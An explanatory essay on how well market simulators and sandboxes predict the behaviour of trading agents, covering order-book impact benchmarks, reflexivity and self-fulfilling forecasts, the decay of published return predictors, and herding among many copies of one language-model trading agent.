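The simplest fix is to add an impact rule to a replay. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) built several such replays to compare with more elaborate simulators. One rule shifts all later recorded prices whenever the agent uses up the best offer. Another moves the price by one tick, the smallest possible price step, and then lets the shift shrink to two thirds of a tick. The agent's trades now affect the prices it gets, but the recorded traders still place the same orders at the same times.

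An *agent-based market* replaces the recording with programs that trade with one another. The best-known platform is ABIDES, which Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019) designed for studying trading agents. It can run the same simulated day twice, with and without one order. Each program has its own source of random numbers, so adding the order doesn't change the sequence the other programs draw from. Any difference between the two runs therefore comes from the order.

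Simulated markets allow an experiment that real markets don't, but the result depends on how the designers programmed the traders. In the study by Byrd and colleagues, the background traders based their beliefs on noisy observations of historical prices, which tended to pull the price back toward its historical level after a large order. In the study by Balch and colleagues, traders valued each additional share less the more they held, so a large purchase changed what they would later bid.

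Fitting such programs to real traders is difficult. *Efficient Calibration of Multi-Agent Simulation Models from Output Series with Bayesian Optimization* (2021) had to set the number, arrival rate and order sizes of each type of trader, and the behavior of the asset's underlying value. Data showing which type of trader placed which order are usually unavailable, and quite different populations might produce similar price histories but react differently to a new order. *Calibrating Over-Parametrized Simulation Models* (2021) tested its fitting method on a simulated market with known settings, so the test can't show whether the programs resemble real traders.

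*Queue-reactive* models simulate the order book without modelling individual traders. They estimate from recordings how likely each kind of event (a new order, a cancellation or a trade) is in each state of the book, and draw the next event from those probabilities. The agent's orders change the book and so affect what follows. But the original models have no memory of past trades, so the simulated market carries on after a metaorder as if nothing had happened, as Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026) explain in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*.

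*Generative* models learn to predict the next order message from earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. The agent's orders become part of the history, so the model's later messages can depend on them. The model has to learn how to react from the recordings, because nobody writes the reaction by hand.

Researchers have mostly judged these models by how closely their output resembles real market data. *LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) compares generated and real distributions of statistics such as trading volume and the time between messages, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. It also compares how the price moves after single events. On Alphabet shares, the best model's response curves differed from the real ones by 2.45 ticks on average, while another model's differed by 126 ticks because its errors had accumulated. The paper leaves the response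 to whole metaorders for later work.

*Repurposing Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting for Scenario-Conditioned Market Impact Modeling* (Linna, Baltakys and colleagues, 2026) inserted invented messages into the input of a trained price forecaster and measured how its forecast changed. The direction of the change matched historical outcomes in 97.2% of the scenarios that had a clear direction. But traders had chosen to place the orders that preceded those outcomes, often for good reasons, so a forecaster can match the outcomes without being able to predict the effect of an order placed for no reason.

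### How the LOB-Impact Benchmark works

Nigmatulin and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure the reaction itself. They tested five neural generators on five stocks, using data from January 2026 that none of the models had trained on. The procedure has four parts:

1. *Free generation.* The model produces messages with no outside orders. In real markets, purchases tend to follow purchases, yet price changes remain nearly unpredictable because other traders absorb the pressure. The researchers check whether the generated market has both features, and whether its price drifts without cause.
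2. *An injected metaorder.* The researchers insert 100 market orders of the stock's median size, spaced so that they make up 10% of all market orders. For AMD, the model generates about 400 messages between one inserted order and the next, or 40,000 in all. Every run has a buying and a selling version, and half the difference between them, $I = \frac{1}{2}(I_{\text{buy}} - I_{\text{sell}})$, is the impact. Any drift common to both versions cancels out.
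3. *A blind run.* The researchers repeat the metaorder, but conceal it from the model. The orders still fill in the simulated order book, but they appear in neither the messages nor the book state that the model receives. Its output is therefore the same as if nobody had traded, and any remaining impact comes from the mechanics of the book.
4. *A silent period.* In separate runs, the researchers insert only 10 orders, then wait ten times as long as the execution took. According to earlier measurements that they cite, real impact falls to about two thirds of its peak within one or two execution times and to about half by the tenth.

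The blind run is in effect a replay test inside the simulator. It is needed because the shape of the impact curve doesn't identify the source of the impact. On AMD, recordings with a fixed impact rule contain no model of other traders, yet they had exponents of 0.73 to 0.81, well within the range of the neural models.

The researchers also checked their measuring method. They found no impact law in the unmodified recording of any stock, and none in 500 trials that contained no effect. When they inserted laws with exponents between 0.5 and 1, the method recovered them, underestimating the exponents by at most 0.11. They ran 1,024 simulations per direction in each phase, spread over 20 trading days. Estimates from fewer than five days looked precise but were often wrong, no matter how many simulations were run per day.

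### A reaction, but the wrong one

All five models responded to the metaorder on all five stocks. In each of the 25 pairs, the impact was at least 3 times as large as in the blind run, and in 16 pairs it was more than 10 times as large. The models had thus learned to react to other people's orders from nothing more than predicting the next message. The reaction was unrealistic, however:

| Stock | Exponent | Amplitude $Y$ | Impact after the silent period, relative to peak |
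|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | 0.66–0.93 | 2.2–8.6 | 0.88–1.36 |
| Microsoft | 0.63–0.86 | 3.1–8.8 | 0.72–1.21 |
| Alphabet | 0.73–1.21 | 1.7–12.6 | 0.18–1.67 |
| Nvidia | 0.97–1.15 | 7.4–19.1 | 0.89–1.67 |
| Electronic Arts | 0.84–1.12 | 12–50 | 1.18–1.37 |
| Real markets (earlier studies) | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Every exponent was too high, and none of the 95% intervals included 0.5. An order four times as large moves the price 3.6 times as far with the highest AMD exponent, 0.93, but only twice as far with an exponent of 0.5.

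The amplitudes were at least three times too large. The error was largest for Electronic Arts, the only one of the five stocks not in the training data. An agent trained in such a market would probably trade too little. In the earlier capacity example, the best order was 4% of daily volume and earned \$2,667. If a simulator had the right exponent but four times the real amplitude, the agent would choose an order of only 0.25% of daily volume and earn about \$420 from it in the real market.

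In 18 of the 25 pairs, impact was larger after the silent period than when the last order filled. The largest declines were in two models on Alphabet, to 0.18 and 0.24 of the peak. The researchers attribute these declines to drift, because the price in those models also drifted strongly during free generation, in one case by \$8.79. Drift common to the buying and selling runs should cancel, so this explanation works only if the two kinds of run drifted differently. The silent period also makes it hard to tell a model with a little relaxation from one with none. On AMD, the rule whose pushes fade to two thirds still showed 0.89 of its peak at the end, because most of the fading happened between orders.

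Nigmatulin and colleagues suspect that the cause is the models' short memory. After a purchase, real traders place new offers that bring the price back down, but a model can't return to an earlier price that is no longer in its input. Three of the models were trained on windows of 500 messages, a small fraction of a metaorder. The other two had windows of 4,000 and did no better, but even 4,000 messages is far too short to settle the question. Another possible cause is that traders had reasons for placing the orders in the training data. A run of purchases often means that more will follow or that the buyer knows something. A model that has learned this will also raise the price after injected orders, although they carry no information.

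A generator's resemblance to real data did not predict how close its exponent came to the square-root value of 0.5. On Microsoft, the generator with the most realistic output by one standard measure had the highest exponent, 0.86, while the one with the exponent closest to 0.5, at 0.63, ranked fourth of five for realism. The correlation between the two rankings also varied by stock, and was 0.54 on Alphabet and −0.71 on Microsoft.

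The benchmark covers one month on one exchange, with one participation rate, one order size per stock and one execution pattern. The researchers estimate that a moderately unusual month could move an exponent beyond its stated margin of error. Even so, such a month would hardly reduce amplitudes of 7 or 50 to 0.5.

### Responses that an agent can exploit

All the injected orders were market orders. A simulator that handled these perfectly might still react badly to other actions. Coletta and colleagues found this problem in LOBGAN, an earlier generative model. When an agent bought steadily for five minutes, the price rose along a realistic curve and then fell back to about two thirds of its peak. But limit orders moved the price even more than market orders did, which the researchers did not expect.

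This made LOBGAN easy to exploit. It had learned that prices tend to rise when more people are waiting to buy than to sell, and it relied too heavily on this pattern. An agent could keep a large buy order waiting just below the best price and a small sell order on the other side. LOBGAN's simulated traders then pushed the price up while the agent accumulated shares, which it sold at the end for a profit. A program trained by trial and error in LOBGAN also learned this strategy, although its only inputs were its own holdings and the gap between buying and selling prices.

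Coletta and colleagues suggest running simple strategies like these as a check on any simulator, because crude trading shouldn't be consistently profitable. They also prefer a simulator that makes profits too hard to one that makes them too easy. That preference makes sense when deciding whether to release an agent, but an agent trained in a simulator that exaggerates the impact of its orders can learn the wrong policy, as the capacity example shows.

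### Putting the response in by hand

Noble and colleagues took a more direct route. They added a memory of recent trades to a queue-reactive model:

$$\phi_t = \sum_{t_k<t} G(t-t_k)\,\varepsilon_k\sqrt{V_k}, \qquad G(t) = \left(1+\frac{t}{50}\right)^{-3/2}$$

Here $\varepsilon_k$ is 1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale, $V_k$ is the trade's size relative to a typical order, and $t$ is in seconds. After net buying, $\phi_t$ is positive and the model multiplies the relative chance of a sale by $e^{m\phi_t}$. After net selling, it makes purchases more likely in the same way.

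At the paper's value of $m$, 0.036, a single purchase of four units makes a sale about 7.5% more likely immediately afterwards and 2.6% more likely after 50 seconds. The effect is small for one trade but accumulates over a metaorder. Without the memory, impact in the model grew linearly with volume and the price stayed at its peak. Adding the memory made impact grow more slowly for larger orders and partly reverse afterwards.

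Adding impact changed which strategies looked best. The researchers gave a simulated trader a signal that predicted prices and varied the largest position it could hold. A higher limit always meant more profit in the plain replay, but once impact was added, profit leveled off or fell beyond a certain point. A developer could use this to choose a position limit, since one chosen from a plain replay would always be too high.

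But the simulator produces this impact curve because the researchers fitted it to a theoretical one. They chose $m$ by running 100,000 simulated price paths and searching for the value that came closest to the theoretical curve, and they call their choice of that curve illustrative. One execution time after the order ends, the theoretical curve has fallen to 41% of its peak, and after ten it is at 15%. The measurements that Nigmatulin and colleagues cite are about two thirds and one half. In a simulator fitted to those measurements, impact would last longer, and the recommended position limit might be different.

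### Does calibration assume the answer?

A test built this way is circular if the simulator's impact curve is treated as evidence of how the market will respond to the agent, because the developer specified that response beforehand. Circularity is less of a problem when the simulator is used to work out the consequences of a response that other people have measured. The square-root law held across stocks and individual traders in Tokyo, so it is a reasonable assumption for a new agent that places ordinary orders. The developer hasn't specified how the cost of market impact interacts with a particular signal, position limit and trading schedule, so the simulator can be used to find out.

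A less circular method is to add a mechanism and test whether it produces realistic impact. In *Modeling metaorder impact with a Non-Markovian Zero Intelligence model* (2025), Ravagnani and Lillo made the balance of simulated buy and sell orders depend on recent price changes. Impact then grew less than proportionally and partly reversed after the order, as it does in real markets. But in the benchmark, this model showed no measurable impact law on any of the five stocks at the default feedback settings, so even a plausible mechanism apparently needs fitting to each market.

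Noble and colleagues also estimated the memory from ordinary trades, by choosing the settings that made the recorded sequence of events most likely. The estimated memory had a similar shape but faded more slowly over the first few minutes. This method doesn't need a theoretical target, but it still relies on trades that people chose to make, so it may mix their reasons for trading with other traders' reactions. *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes* (2026) instead starts with an observed metaorder and simulates what the market might have done without it, but a model has to supply the missing history.

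A measured law can also be used to reject a simulator. The square-root law wasn't built into the neural generators, so comparing them with it was a real test, and they failed. The same comparison would be weak evidence for a model fitted to the law, which needs to be tested on something its developers didn't use for fitting. If they fit it to the rise in price during a metaorder, they can check the fall in price afterwards, or the response to larger orders and to limit orders.

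These checks need measurements of real trades, which exist only for the kinds of orders that people have already placed. If other traders learn to recognize a new agent and change their strategies in response, their new behavior will not appear in the old messages used to train a generative model or the old metaorders used to calibrate other models.

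## When people respond to the agent's presence

If people hear about an agent, it can change its environment before it acts. Suppose a company announces that its shopping agent negotiated 12% off list prices in sandbox tests. Sellers who read the announcement may raise their list prices before the agent makes its first offer. A simulator fitted to past negotiations would not predict this increase, because the sellers are responding to their beliefs about the agent rather than to its actions.

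### Reflexivity and related ideas

*Reflexivity* is a two-way influence between a system and people's beliefs about it. The investor George Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle*, derives it from two propositions, that people's views of a situation they take part in never match it perfectly, and that these imperfect views change the situation through people's actions. Thinking therefore has a *cognitive* function, to understand the world, and a *manipulative* function, to change it in the thinker's favor. When both operate at once, facts are no longer an independent check on a belief, because the belief may have helped to produce them.

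One of Soros's examples is a company that sells new shares at an inflated price. Suppose it earns \$10 million a year and has 10 million shares, so it earns \$1 per share. Investors overrate it and pay \$40 a share. The company sells 1 million new shares for \$40 million and invests the money at 5%, which brings in another \$2 million a year. It now earns \$12 million on 11 million shares, or \$1.09 per share. At a price of \$10, the same sale would have reduced earnings to \$0.95 per share. The investors' mistake has raised the company's earnings per share, which may encourage them to pay even more. Soros thinks this process eventually breaks down, when beliefs have moved too far from reality.

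Market impact differs from a response to the agent's presence because an anonymous order moves the price the same way whoever sends it. Other traders are responding to the agent itself only if knowing who sent the order would change what they do.

The sociologist Robert Merton popularized the *self-fulfilling prophecy*. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) quotes him defining it as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false idea come true. In his best-known case, depositors hear a false rumor that a sound bank is failing, rush to withdraw their money, and so ruin the bank. A self-fulfilling prophecy is a special case of reflexivity in which the belief ends up true. A self-defeating prophecy instead prevents what it predicts.

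The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns measured under one policy may disappear under another, because people adapt to the policy they expect. This is the *Lucas critique*. In older data, for example, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. If a government raises inflation to exploit this pattern, workers and firms come to expect higher prices and build them into wages, so unemployment doesn't stay low. The same objection applies to replay tests of a new policy.

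Donald MacKenzie, another sociologist, uses the term *performativity* for the way financial models change the markets they describe. His main case is the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options, published in 1973. Option prices in Chicago at first differed noticeably from the formula. Traders then used it to look for options that were too cheap or too expensive, and their trades moved prices closer to it. This effect didn't depend on what traders believed about who else used the formula. After the crash of October 1987, the fit got worse again.

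### An argument against all sandbox forecasts

The strongest argument against predicting an agent's behavior from a sandbox has three premises:

1. People respond to what they believe about an agent.
2. These beliefs include its test results and its track record.
3. No sandbox contains these beliefs.

One argument against sandbox testing is that no sandbox can forecast what will happen after release. The economist Oskar Morgenstern made a similar argument about economic forecasts in 1928. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, he held that publishing an authoritative forecast would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and invalidated the forecast.

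People respond to what they believe about an agent, but only if they know it exists and have a reason to care. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. People won't respond this way to a small trading program they have never heard of. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, describes the effect as strongest when the people who see a signal also determine the outcome, as traders do in financial markets. The response can also help the agent, as the smaller impact of announced orders on Hyperliquid suggests.

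Test results can influence people only if people learn about them. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which may. A developer can avoid this effect by keeping a sandbox result private. The agent's track record is harder to hide, because sellers who deal with the agent every day will learn how it bargains. A private test might therefore be accurate for the agent's first week but not for its first year.

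A reactive simulation can model the beliefs of real people outside the sandbox, though it can't contain the beliefs themselves. For example, developers could tell simulated sellers about the agent's test results and observe what prices they set. This is difficult, Soros explains, because testers can infer people's views only from what they say and do. If testers leave those views out, the same outward conditions may go with very different beliefs, so repeating the conditions doesn't repeat the experiment. This is a good reason to expect large errors from simulated beliefs, but it doesn't show that forecasting is impossible. Even Soros expects social science to produce useful generalizations, as long as nobody treats them as timeless laws.

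Even developers who knew exactly how sellers respond might appear unable to publish a correct forecast. Suppose sellers raise their prices by half the saving the company publishes. If it publishes 12%, the agent saves buyers only 6%. If the company corrects its figure to 6%, sellers raise their prices less, and the agent saves buyers 9%. Every correction seems to make the new figure wrong too.

### A public forecast that comes true

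Grunberg and Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in a separate paper of the same year, showed that this difficulty has a solution. Let $R(f)$ be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast $f$. If the outcome always lies within fixed bounds and $R$ is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, at least one forecast satisfies

$$f = R(f)$$

When outcomes lie between 0 and 100, a forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 100 can't be too low. The error $R(f) - f$ is therefore zero or above at $f = 0$ and zero or below at $f = 100$. Since the error can't jump as the forecast rises, it must equal zero at some forecast from 0 to 100.

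Suppose a museum publishes a forecast of Saturday's visitors, and people who dislike crowds stay away when the number is high. A forecast of $f$ visitors brings $80 - 0.5f$. If the museum forecasts 80 visitors, 40 come. If it forecasts 40, 60 come. The correct forecast solves

$$f = 80 - 0.5f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{80}{1.5} \approx 53.3$$

People come in whole numbers, of course, but a forecast of 53 would bring 53 or 54. In the same way, the company with the shopping agent should publish a saving of 8%. Sellers would then raise their prices by 4%, and the 12% from the sandbox would become 8%. (This treats the two percentages as if they simply subtract.)

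In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), their reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, Grunberg and Modigliani complained that he had misunderstood their theorem after starting from the endless series of corrections. A forecaster who knows $R$ can solve the equation for a forecast that will stay correct once published, without first publishing a series of wrong ones. Simon applied the same reasoning to elections, where a forecast may lead some voters to join the likely winner and others to help the underdog.

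### When the response jumps

The theorem fails if the response isn't continuous. The economist Brian Arthur gave an example in 1994, named after the El Farol bar in Santa Fe. One hundred people each enjoy an evening there only if fewer than 60 come. Suppose they all believe a published forecast of attendance. If the forecast is below 60, all 100 go, and if it is 60 or more, nobody goes, so no forecast can be correct.

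The jump can disappear if people differ from one another or are undecided. Suppose the share of people who go falls steadily from 100% at a forecast of 50 to zero at a forecast of 70. A forecast of $f$ between those points brings $350 - 5f$ people, so a forecast of 58.3 comes true. *Fixed points and free will* makes the same point about a single agent who learns the probabilities of its own next actions. If the agent chooses at random, and its probabilities change continuously with what it learns, some forecast will be correct even for a contrarian.

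Researchers disagree about how often real responses are continuous. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintains that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version. The sociologist Richard Henshel considered continuity unrealistic and concluded that the theorem rarely applies, according to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023). *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) finds that a statistically correct prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data. For agents, continuity probably depends on who is responding. Thousands of independent shoppers will respond more smoothly than a few large firms, or than a regulator who bans any agent with an error rate above a limit.

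Forecasters can also deal with a jump by randomizing their forecasts. At El Farol, suppose someone publishes a forecast of 59 on about 59% of nights and 60 on the rest. All 100 people come when the forecast is 59 and nobody comes when it is 60, so average attendance is 59.4, equal to the average forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a much more general result. For bounded outcomes, a forecaster can efficiently learn a randomized forecast that is right on average across many groups of cases chosen in advance, however sharply outcomes respond to the forecast.

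A forecast that is right on average may still be of little use. The El Farol forecaster is wrong by 41 or 60 people every night, with an average miss of about 49. Always publishing 59 would miss by only 41, although it would always be too low. Perdomo shows that a forecast can pass every such check of its averages and still explain none of the variation in what happens.

### Finding the right forecast

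More than one forecast can be correct when people respond to it. Suppose 100 people have money in a bank, and its managers publish how many they expect to withdraw it tomorrow. Five people withdraw if the forecast is 20 or fewer, and 95 do if it is 60 or more, with the number rising linearly in between. A forecast of 5, 32 or 95 would then come true, but publishing 5 leads to a quiet day, while publishing 95 destroys the bank. A perfect forecasting record therefore doesn't show that the forecasts had no effect on events. Economists studied similar cases in the 1980s as "sunspot" equilibria, in which an otherwise irrelevant signal can determine which outcome people settle on.

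A correct forecast can also be unstable. In the version of El Farol where people differ, if a forecaster is slightly wrong and publishes 60, 50 people will come. If the forecaster then publishes each night's attendance as the next night's forecast, attendance goes to 100, then 0, then 100 again. Small errors grow because each additional person in the forecast keeps five people away. The same kind of instability can stop repeated retraining from reaching a stable policy.

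The most serious difficulty for a sandbox is that the developers have to know $R$. Suppose the museum had tested its forecasts without showing them to anyone, and found that 80 people come when nobody expects a crowd. It would have found the same thing whether a public forecast of $f$ brought $80 - 0.5f$ visitors or $80 - f$. The correct public forecast is 53.3 in the first case and 40 in the second. If the museum published 53.3 in the second case, only about 27 people would come.

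As with the sensitivity of a market, the museum can learn the slope only by publishing forecasts and seeing how people respond. Perdomo's method also uses the outcomes that follow published forecasts, but it doesn't require the response to be smooth.

### What happens after researchers publish a backtest

Even if people respond to an agent's published results, the response may be too small to matter. The best evidence on its size comes from finance, where academics publish patterns that would have made money in the past and traders can act on them.

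McLean and Pontiff (2017), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 characteristics that earlier studies had found to predict stock returns, such as a company's size or its recent price gains. For most characteristics, they formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and sold the fifth with the lowest. They then compared each portfolio's returns during the years the original study covered, between the end of its data and publication, and after publication.

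The portfolios earned an average of 0.58% a month in the original samples. Compared with that average, returns were 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. If a pattern came partly from luck or from searching through many candidates, its returns should fall as soon as the original sample ends. Most traders, however, learn about the pattern only when the study is published. The 26% drop is therefore an estimate of statistical bias, and the further drop of 32 percentage points is an estimate of the effect of traders who learned from the publication.

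Some traders had probably read drafts before publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper bound on bias and the 32 points as a lower bound on the effect of publication. Other changes over the years could also have reduced returns, but the fall after publication remained when they allowed for a trend over time.

Other findings also point to traders. Returns fell more for predictors that had looked more profitable, and returns after publication were lower for predictors whose stocks were easy to trade. Trading volume in the affected stocks rose. Short selling also rose for stocks predicted to do badly, relative to those predicted to do well. (Short sellers borrow shares and sell them to profit from a fall in price.) Portfolios based on a published predictor also began to move more closely with portfolios based on other published predictors, as one would expect if the same investors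 were trading on both.

The split between bias and response is less certain than the total. In a 2013 draft covering 82 predictors, McLean and Pontiff estimated that returns fell by about 10% before publication and 35% after it. In the later version, the estimate of bias more than doubled, while the part attributable to traders rose from 25 to 32 percentage points. The evidence for a substantial response is therefore fairly consistent, although nobody observed what the same predictors would have earned if the studies had not been published.

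These results weaken the argument against all sandbox forecasts, because they describe people's average response without a model of anyone's beliefs. If the same percentages applied to a newly published strategy that earned 1% a month in its backtest, a reasonable forecast would be about 0.42% a month, though this could be far off for any one strategy. A similar forecast for an agent that negotiates or drives would require a history of published tests and later results for that kind of agent, which new kinds of agents don't have.

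### Do language-model signals wear out?

Researchers have begun to look for a similar decline in trading signals from language models. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, had GPT-4 classify news headlines about 4,123 US stocks as good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. Their strategy was to buy the stocks with good news and sell those with bad news. The headlines all appeared after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorized how prices reacted.

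The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell steadily:

| Period | Annualized Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 |

In Lopez-Lira and Tang's theoretical model, prices reflect news better as language models improve and more investors use them, which leaves less profit for each user. They call the falling ratios "suggestive evidence" of this. Lopez-Lira told i3-invest that the basic form of the strategy had probably already stopped working.

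The timing fits this explanation only in part. More than half of the total decline had occurred by 2022, and almost all of the 2022 figure comes from months before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November. The starting figure is also imprecise because it covers a single quarter, and an annualized Sharpe ratio from so few days has a standard error of about 2. The later decline, from 3.68 to 1.22, fits the spread of language models better, but other changes in the market could also have caused it.

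Newer data also show a weak signal. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi and Parvini, 2026), a model fine-tuned on news from 2024 and 2025 predicted returns on S&P 500 stocks. The daily correlation between its predictions and the returns that followed (the information coefficient) was 0.055 and 0.065 in two validation quarters, but 0.020 in a blinded test from January to July 2026. Three commercial models' readings of the news matched the price change between one day's close and the next day's opening, but not the change after the opening. The price already reflected the news by the time a trader could act at the opening.

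We would expect this if many traders now used language models to read the news overnight. But it doesn't show that these traders caused the change, because fast traders with older methods could have the same effect. The lower score in 2026 could also come from overfitting or exogenous drift.

Memorization can cause an equally large decline without any response from other traders. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the Sharpe ratios of language-model trading agents fell by 51% to 62% after the end of the models' training data. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026), a GPT-based model received only a company's ticker symbol and the dates. It correctly named the direction of the price change for 59.2% of earnings announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. A backtest on the earlier announcements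 would have made the model look better than it was, and the later decline could easily be mistaken for the effect of competition from other traders.

A simulation can isolate the effect of adoption because the researchers choose how many traders use a model. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market with language-model traders, noise traders who place random orders, and a market maker. As language models replaced more of the noise traders, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value for all three model families tested. This makes it plausible that adoption reduces profits, since a price that already equals the true value leaves nothing for the next trader to exploit. But almost any sensible trader would improve on random orders, and the experiment does not estimate how much adoption has reduced profits in real markets.

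A better test would compare two trading signals over the same months, both from models whose training data ended before then. One signal would come from a popular model with a published prompt, and the other from a method its developers had kept secret. General market changes would affect both. If the public signal weakened much more, as the published predictors did in McLean and Pontiff's data, that would be much stronger evidence that other traders had adopted it.

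## Many copies of one agent acting together

Traders who use the same signal tend to place the same orders at the same time, so a test that is accurate for one agent can be wrong for a thousand copies of it. Suppose a trading agent buys or sells 100 shares at a time in a stock with a daily volume of a million shares. One order is 0.01% of the day's volume and hardly moves the price, so a sandbox without market impact is accurate enough. But if a thousand people run the agent and every copy buys on the same morning, their orders total 10% of the day's volume. All of them pay more than the test predicted, and the higher price may change what they do next.

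### How small orders add up

If the copies decide independently, most purchases cancel against sales. Let each of $N$ agents buy or sell $q$ shares with equal probability, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two agents' orders. The typical size of their combined net order (its standard deviation) is

$$q\sqrt{N\,[1 + (N-1)\rho]}$$

For orders of 100 shares, this gives:

| Agents | Independent ($\rho = 0$) | Slightly alike ($\rho = 0.1$) | Identical ($\rho = 1$) |
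|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 316 | 436 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 3,302 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3,162 | 31,765 | 100,000 |

A correlation of 0.1 means that two agents make the same choice 55% of the time instead of 50%. A tester who compared two agents would hardly notice. This correlation makes the net order of ten agents only 1.4 times as large as it would be if they were independent, but it makes the net order of a thousand agents ten times as large. A tester who runs ten copies in a sandbox can therefore miss the problem almost as easily as one who runs a single copy.

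*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* applies the same arithmetic to the average of many agents' actions. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one agent's action, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\sigma^2$$

The left-hand term shrinks as the number of agents grows, but $\rho\sigma^2$ stays the same. To estimate $\rho\sigma^2$, the researchers had seven language models trade in 64 invented market situations and removed the part of each model's trading explained by the gap between price and true value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010. Averaging over very many of these models would thus reduce the variance about as much as averaging over two independent ones.

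Pairs of more capable models were more alike, and having the same developer made no clear difference. But the seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) also found shared errors in live trading recommendations, and those errors leaned toward buying.

### Crowded trades before language models

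In August 2007, several prominent hedge funds that picked stocks by computer lost between 5% and more than 30%, according to reports cited by the magazine CFO. In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) suggest that one or more large funds closed out their positions in a hurry, probably to raise cash or reduce risk, and that this moved prices against funds with similar positions, which then had to close out some of theirs. Their explanation rests on fund returns and simulations of one strategy. In a later study with transaction data, they placed the main sell-off between the market's opening and 1 p.m. on August 6, and concluded that market makers temporarily withdrew capital starting on August 8. A fund could not have predicted any of this from a backtest, because old prices don't show how many other funds hold the same positions.

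The flash crash of May 2010 was much faster, with prices falling by about 9% and recovering within the hour (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*). A large sell program was under way, and the market could absorb fewer orders as prices became more volatile. Similar trading programs may have sold together, but each sale also moved the price further because buyers had withdrawn.

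### Thousands of vaults, one model

The company DX Research Group ran DX Terminal Pro, a trading contest with real money, from February 26 to March 18, 2026. The company's staff describe the results in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026). Users put cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts called vaults, of which 3,454 were active. The same language model, Qwen3-235B, made the trading decisions for every vault, in a market of only 12 small tokens. Users could write instructions and adjust five sliders for settings such as risk and trade size, but they couldn't choose individual trades.

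1,544 vaults, or 45% of the active ones, bought a token named FEET within one hour on March 1. The company also counted 3,878 selling cascades, in which at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes. The contest produced about 300,000 transactions, and if half were sales spread evenly over tokens and time, chance alone would produce a few hundred cascades. The actual number is about ten times higher, but some tokens and hours are busier than others even when nobody copies anyone, which may explain part of the difference.

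Portfolios also grew more alike. The average overlap between two vaults, measured as the number of tokens both held divided by the number that either held, rose from 0.304 to 0.473. Part of this increase may have occurred because the contest periodically eliminated the weakest token, which left fewer to choose from. If two vaults each hold four tokens chosen at random, their average overlap is 0.22 when 12 tokens are available and 0.36 when eight are.

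The vaults shared a model but did not all act alike. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), the company's earlier paper on the contest, reports that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when some vaults bought a token and others sold it. Different sliders, instructions and existing holdings led the same model to opposite decisions. However, a period with one purchase and a hundred sales would also count, so this figure doesn't show that buying and selling were balanced.

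A test before launch had already shown that every copy can share the same misunderstanding. When the contest eliminated a token named DOGPANTS, its holders were owed compensation, but the prompt emphasized the falling price. The agents issued 4,938 sell orders in three hours. After the developers rewrote the prompt to explain the payout first, agents in the affected test group invested 78.0% of their money, up from 42.9%. Running many copies in a sandbox can therefore expose a shared error, at least when the sandbox contains the event that triggers it.

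### The same screen or each other?

The vaults couldn't exchange messages, but they could influence one another. Each purchase of FEET raised the trading volume and price momentum that the model was given when it next made a decision for another vault. The copies may also have agreed because they had the same prompt and tendencies. Barton and colleagues say that they can't isolate a single cause.

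If copies agree because they see the same screen, running one agent repeatedly on that screen will reveal the agreement. But if each purchase makes the next one more likely, the tester needs a market that changes as the agents trade.

There is good evidence that shared habits and screens affect what agents choose. When the company swapped token names in the same market data, models chose tokens named after animals more often than other tokens. In a later fleet the company ran, agents saw a list of the three assets with the largest price gains, and they chose the third-place asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth-place one, which wasn't on the list (Barton and colleagues give an interval of 1.49 to 2.06). Most of these agents traded with simulated money, so their orders couldn't have put an asset on the list. In DX Terminal Pro, where the agents' trades did move prices, a similar preference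 for whatever the screen showed could have reinforced itself through those prices.

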